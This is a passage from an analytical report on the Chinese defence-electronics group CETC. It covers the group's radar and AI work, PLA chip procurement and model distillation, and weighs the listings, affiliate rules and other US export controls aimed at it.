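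Wu Jiutao, an expert at the institute, said the YLC-34 leads its class in power and precision. Xinhua Daily gives no figures for either, and no error rate for the classification. Even a radar that mistook only 1 per cent of birds for drones would give its crew ten false alarms a day if it tracked 1,000 birds daily, and the crew might stop trusting the software before a real drone arrived.

CETC is also marketing these radars abroad as part of a "protection family", and PLA Daily describes the company's electronic-warfare equipment at the show as an export line. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026) reported that the armed forces also wanted the show to display strength to a domestic audience and to foreign governments. The PLA may have better versions of the radars, the same ones or none. But a company that hopes to export a radar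 usually needs a working product, so these exhibits are somewhat stronger evidence of finished engineering than a concept paper.

### Distilled models and language models

In the Jamestown Foundation article *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) cites two CETC papers relevant to whether the group can make large AI models useful on limited hardware and in security work.

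The first, by Liu Wei (2025), comes from CETC's smart city institute. To fit security models onto the processors inside street cameras, engineers there used distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A teacher might rate a blurred face as 70 per cent likely to be person A, 25 per cent person B and 5 per cent person C. The student learns from all three numbers, which contain more information than the answer "A" alone. According to Cheung, the resulting cameras can identify individual faces in a crowd in poor light.

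This is a policing tool, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA has received. But the technique has military uses, since a small drone also has limited computing power and may lose its link to a larger computer. The paper's title doesn't identify the teacher models. Cheung cites the work as an example of public-security research that appears to distill mostly Chinese models, so it is not evidence that CETC copied an American one.

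The second paper (Ren Hengyi, Sun Zhi and colleagues, 2026) comes from the 30th institute. Cheung writes that the institute used distillation to build tools for collecting intelligence, detecting malware and tracing cyberattacks to their source. But the paper's title in Cheung's notes translates as "Survey on applications of large language models in cyber threat analysis", and a survey normally reviews tools that other people have made.

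Some of the article's notes don't match its text, which is another reason for caution. For example, it cites a paper on watermarks for its account of hidden commands in pictures of tanks. Without stronger evidence, it is safest to conclude only that the 30th institute has studied these uses. The title doesn't show that the institute built any of the tools or used American models.

### What would settle the dispute

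Evidence of deliveries would help most in establishing whether the PLA has adopted these systems. A photograph of CAEIT's truck launcher in one brigade could just show a trial. If launchers of the same type appeared in several brigades, with trained crews and reloads, the PLA would almost certainly have adopted them. For command software, the equivalent would be accounts from several headquarters that officers routinely use Zhishu.

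Exercises could show whether the equipment works under pressure. The most useful reports would include how many drones took off, how many the other side jammed or shot down, and what the rest did next. For Zhishu, they would include how often officers rejected its answers and why. Official accounts of exercises tend to be flattering, so a report that described failures would be more convincing than another video of drones flying in perfect formation.

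Follow-on orders would be easier for outsiders to find. If the 54th institute's drone simulator was useful, the PLA might buy more copies, pay for maintenance or order an update when the drone changed. If the 28th institute's $5.1 million data system worked, other commands might want it too. McFaul and colleagues note that the PLA's requests for bids describe the technology in more detail than its award notices do. Researchers could follow a product from the first requirement into regular use by matching the request to an award and then to later maintenance orders.

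The PLA has good reasons to hide purchases of an attack swarm, so a lack of public orders would be weak evidence that it has none. But the PLA already publishes contracts for simulators and data systems, so if years passed with no repeat orders for any of CETC's, the first reading would become much harder to defend.

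## Whether US restrictions on CETC work

The United States limits what CETC's institutes can buy, stops the Pentagon from contracting with the group and forbids Americans to invest in it. Separate laws govern these measures, so a restriction on one part of CETC may not apply to another.

### What each measure forbids

The Entity List matters most for equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list, and anyone sending a listed organization goods covered by US export rules needs a license. Those goods include American products and some foreign products made with American technology. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018), which covered four CETC institutes, set a "presumption of denial", meaning officials normally refuse the license. The license requirement applies even if a listed institute is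 only a middleman. It also applies to resale within China, though American officials have little chance of detecting it.

The Section 1260H list is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The law behind it "simply requires publication", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but other laws attach penalties to being listed. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. CETC sells little, if anything, to the Pentagon, so these bans probably do it little harm. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), warns that listed companies are also more likely to fall under the investment ban.

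CETC has been under that ban since June 2021. It forbids Americans to trade the public securities of companies on a Treasury Department list. But CETC itself has no listed shares, and the Treasury doesn't automatically extend the ban to subsidiaries. An American fund could legally buy shares in a listed subsidiary such as CETC Blue Sky unless the Treasury adds that subsidiary to the list.

### Which parts of CETC are listed

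BIS has listed CETC's institutes one at a time or in small groups. A 2014 Federal Register notice added the 29th Institute. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) tightened the rules for the 54th Institute, which was already listed, so that exporters needed a license to send it even the least sensitive goods. The same change covered CETC's 10th and 20th institutes, in Chengdu and Xi'an, under other names.

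The largest group came in August 2018, when 27 of the 44 new names were CETC institutes or their subordinates. Later additions appear in announcements by the Department of Commerce and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity List for Supporting Chinese, Iranian Militaries* (2021) and in a December 2022 notice in the Federal Register (2022). The Pentagon's current list is in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). These are the main listings since 2018:

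| Date | List | Part of CETC | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Entity List | 13th and 55th institutes, with 14 subordinates | Illicit procurement for unauthorized military use |
| August 2018 | Entity List | 14th and 38th institutes, with 9 subordinates | Unacceptable risk of military use or diversion |
| August 2020 | Entity List | 7th institute and subordinates | Helping China militarize disputed outposts in the South China Sea |
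| June 2021 | Investment ban | CETC | Work in the defense or surveillance sector |
| December 2021 | Entity List | 52nd institute | Support for China's military |
| August 2022 | Entity List | 43rd and 58th institutes | Acquiring US goods for military modernization |
| December 2022 | Entity List | 28th institute, CETC LES and CETC Cloud | Links to AI chips and the defense industry |
| February 2023 | Entity List | 48th institute | Support for military airships and balloons |
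| May 2024 | Entity List | Several CETC units | Seeking US goods for quantum technology |
| June 2026 | Section 1260H | CETC, with its 14th, 15th and 32nd institutes | State ownership and ties to the PLA and two government bodies |

In June 2026 the Pentagon also listed three CETC companies separately, including the network-security firm formerly called Westone. The only reason it gave for listing the other two, CETC Digital Technology and CETC Potevio, was that SASAC, the state-assets agency, indirectly owns them.

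BIS linked the 28th institute and 20 other organizations to AI chips for the Chinese military. It also applied a stricter rule to this group, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. The rule extends the license requirement to many chips made outside the United States with American technology.

CAEIT is not named in the 2018 rule or in the Pentagon's entry for CETC, and it doesn't appear to be on the Entity List in its own right. Other rules still restrict sensitive exports to any military user in China and require a license to export the most advanced AI chips to any Chinese customer. But a supplier of ordinary electronics who checks only the Entity List could find no match for CAEIT.

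### The suspended rule on affiliates

BIS tried to close part of this gap in September 2025. Its "affiliates rule" extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed bodies (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Suppose the 14th institute owns 30 per cent of an electronics company and the 38th owns 25 per cent. Together they hold 55 per cent, so the company would need the same licenses as the institutes.

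The rule was in force for about six weeks. Washington suspended it in November 2025, and in exchange Beijing suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The US suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. China extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities by the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

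As of December 2026, an unlisted CETC subsidiary is not automatically covered by its owner's listing. The rule that would cover it will return in January unless its suspension is extended again, but even if it returns, it probably won't cover CAEIT. The rule applies to entities that a listed body owns, not to sister institutes, and BIS has listed CETC institutes but apparently not the parent group.

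### The case for cutting CETC off

US officials believe that China's military still wants American technology and that the United States should not supply it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the 43rd and 58th institutes, the enforcement official Matthew Axelrod promised to "deny the PRC access to sensitive U.S. technologies". BIS (2022) described its new listings in December 2022 as a response to China's use of AI in military modernization and in human rights abuses.

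The 2018 rule partly supports this view. BIS said it had specific facts showing that the 13th and 55th institutes, which both make semiconductors, were involved in buying American goods illicitly. CETC would have had little reason to take that risk if it could have found equally good parts in China. But the evidence is not public and is now more than eight years old.

Legislators add that delay is expensive. In a joint report of November 20, 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China cite the telecommunications company Huawei as an example. American carriers kept buying Huawei's equipment after a congressional committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove and replace it. The chairmen fear the same pattern with Chinese AI models. Most of the report concerns American companies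 that use those models, so it bears on CETC only indirectly.

US controls can be useful to Washington even if some chips get through. A smuggled chip may cost more, arrive late and come without technical support, which could delay a CETC radar by a year or force engineers to accept a weaker processor.

### Beijing's objections

Beijing calls the lists an abuse of security claims. After the Pentagon expanded its list in June 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce called the change a "wrongful act", according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites an expert who accused Washington of using sanctions and lists to suppress Chinese companies.

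The Pentagon's reasons give Beijing something to work with. They mostly describe affiliations and don't accuse companies of particular sales or acts. SASAC oversees many civilian businesses as well as arms makers, so indirect ownership by it is weak evidence that a computer company serves the PLA. The suspension of the affiliates rule helps Beijing too, since Washington treated a measure it had justified on security grounds as something it could trade. (American officials could reply that rare earths also matter for security, because weapons makers need them.)

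The objection is much weaker for CETC than for a company such as the carmaker BYD, which is also on the Pentagon's list, because CETC openly supplies the PLA. China uses similar tools. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities and forbade people in any country to pass Chinese-made goods to them. One of the ten was a unit of L3Harris, whose predecessor once worked with CETC's 54th institute.

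### Dependence on American chips

The best public evidence on whether the PLA wants American chips comes from its own purchase requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents and describes hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced US-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy freely. The laboratory wanted to use AI models in research on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which help determine how an object appears on radar or heat sensors. Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to run simulations.

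The PLA has also tried to rent computing power. In July 2024, one unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster from a supplier that could offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A US rule issued on November 16, 2026, adds controls on some remote access to computing power through foreign data centers (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The rule could make it harder to rent computing power abroad, but it would do little to restrict the use of chips already in Chinese data centers.

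These examples are requests by PLA units. None is a CETC purchase, and none shows that the chips arrived. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't estimate how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the documents require domestic technology. The documents do show that some military researchers still preferred American hardware in 2025, despite political pressure to buy Chinese.

Nvidia disputes the importance of such purchases. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns and doesn't need them to build its military. The company has also argued that small quantities of old, second-hand chips don't enable anything new.

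The second argument is convincing for training a large model from scratch. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Sixteen similar chips would need 175,000 hours, or about 20 years. But running a finished model takes far less computing. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The laboratory could run several copies at once and adapt a smaller model to its own data. A small number of chips is enough for much of the AI work a CETC institute would want to do.

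McFaul and Bresnick think American chips help the PLA more broadly through China's civilian AI companies. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, and the PLA has asked for systems built on those models for tasks that include coordinating unmanned vehicles. Slowing the civilian companies would therefore also slow the military.

The House committees' report includes similar requests. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA sought servers in January 2026 for an "intelligent command information system" that would support work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. CETC's 28th institute specializes in command systems, so CETC could plausibly supply such a system using another company's model. If it did, a limit on Alibaba's chips might affect CETC more than another listing of a CETC institute would.

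### Suppliers outside the lists

Skeptics argue that restricted goods still reach the companies named on US lists, and that the lists miss many of the PLA's suppliers. The Georgetown contract study found that most of the nontraditional vendors, which report no state ownership, were not under US sanctions. Together they won more than eight times as many contracts as CETC.

That comparison overstates how easily the PLA could do without CETC. State companies won much larger awards on average, so if CETC's awards were typical of state companies, the vendors earned only about twice as much as CETC. A small software company might replace a CETC data-processing module, but it couldn't build an early-warning radar. The larger problem for Washington is that a company not on US restriction lists can buy American goods more easily and then work with CETC.

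BIS has long known that listing companies by name is a weak form of control. In 2018 it listed the institutes without advance notice, partly because they might have used the time to set up new aliases or change addresses. Its entries for the 13th institute's subordinates include "Hebei Bowel Technology" and "Hubei PoshingElectronics", which look like misspellings. An exporter whose software searches only for the correct names might miss an order that used one of the misspelled ones.

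Skeptics of lists can still support other controls. McFaul and Bresnick, who worked on the contract study, want to limit China's access to advanced chips. A limit on the whole country doesn't depend on knowing which company is buying for the PLA, but it affects far more civilian businesses, which makes Beijing's complaint that the US is suppressing Chinese industry harder to dismiss.

### Learning from American models

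Chinese researchers can also benefit from American AI by distilling American models, which doesn't require importing hardware. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the PLA and other military institutions use distillation widely. The Jamestown Foundation compiled some of the research, and its fellow Sunny Cheung analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters searched the literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

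In one case, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. Cheung reports that the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the two models' summaries. Reuters calls Unit 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force because its number begins with 96.

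GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and summarizing code is a narrow task. Cheung notes that Chinese journals often publish work one or two years after researchers finish it, so the papers probably understate what the PLA can do today. Cheung still concludes that distillation's role in Chinese AI is "not decisive". The two CETC papers in the Jamestown review don't change that conclusion, since neither is good evidence that CETC copied an American model.

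CETC may also benefit from distillation by civilian companies. US agencies have accused six Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot has denied distilling its Kimi K3 model. Beijing calls the American position AI "hegemonism" and says that US companies have done similar things. Several of the accused companies release models that CETC can download and run on its own computers, and the Entity List can't stop it from doing so.

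According to the House committees' report, Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, is on the Entity List, yet its newest downloadable model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Skeptics of the restrictions can take this as evidence that listing a company doesn't keep it away from the frontier of AI. The committees see it as a reason for stronger measures, because they believe that much of China's progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

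Distillation could help CETC's 28th institute build a better staff assistant, but it can't supply the physical components CETC might want from abroad for its radars, such as transmitters and fast signal processors. Hardware controls may therefore continue to affect some institutes long after Chinese software has caught up.

### Hikvision and Xinjiang

Some restrictions concern policing more than war. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined a phone app that police in Xinjiang used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data on residents and flags people for investigation. The app treated lawful behavior, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, as suspicious. Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering, which CETC fully owned at the time, developed it. BIS had listed that company in August 2018, but for illicit military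 procurement. BIS listed Hikvision, CETC's camera affiliate, over Xinjiang in October 2019. Hikvision was still on the Entity List in December 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022), and apparently remains there. It is also under the investment ban and on the Pentagon's January 2025 list, according to PolicyRisk's *Pentagon Adds More Chinese Companies to Military Blacklist*. Whether Xinjiang's police still use the same platform is hard to establish from outside. Many supporters of these listings consider keeping American technology out of such systems reason enough for them, even if the police can buy Chinese replacements.

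### Evidence of a slowdown

There is no good public evidence yet that the controls have slowed CETC's military work. The 14th institute has been on the Entity List since 2018 and exhibited two new radars in 2026. The 28th was added in December 2022 and has since presented the Zhishu command system and the Huben robot team. The listings didn't stop either institute from developing products, but these products may have been later, more expensive or worse than they would have been with American parts. The 2024 fall in CETC's arms revenue probably had more to do with the corruption investigations than with the controls.

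Examining CETC's equipment would help show whether the controls work. CETC is marketing its new radars abroad, so a foreign buyer's engineers may eventually be able to see which chips are inside. If they found Chinese processors that ran hotter or tracked fewer targets than the American ones in an older model, the controls would have made the radars measurably worse. Finding recent American chips would suggest that some are still getting past the controls.

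Researchers could also compare institutes that BIS listed at different times. It listed the 14th and 38th institutes more than four years before the 28th. If the average delay on new products grew between 2018 and 2022 by twelve months at the first two and by four months at the 28th, the extra eight months might be an effect of the controls. Radars and command software pose different technical problems, so researchers would need to compare several institutes and check whether the gap existed before 2018. They would also have to allow for Beijing's pressure to buy domestic parts, which could cause delays even without US controls.

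The PLA's purchase requests could supply some of the missing data. If a laboratory asked for H100s, received no bids and then settled for a weaker Chinese chip, that would clearly show that the controls had an effect. If the same laboratory got its H100s within a month at close to the normal price, the controls would have had very little effect. BIS's license records would show how many sales to CETC the agency had refused, but not how many chips were smuggled or whether CETC found a good replacement.
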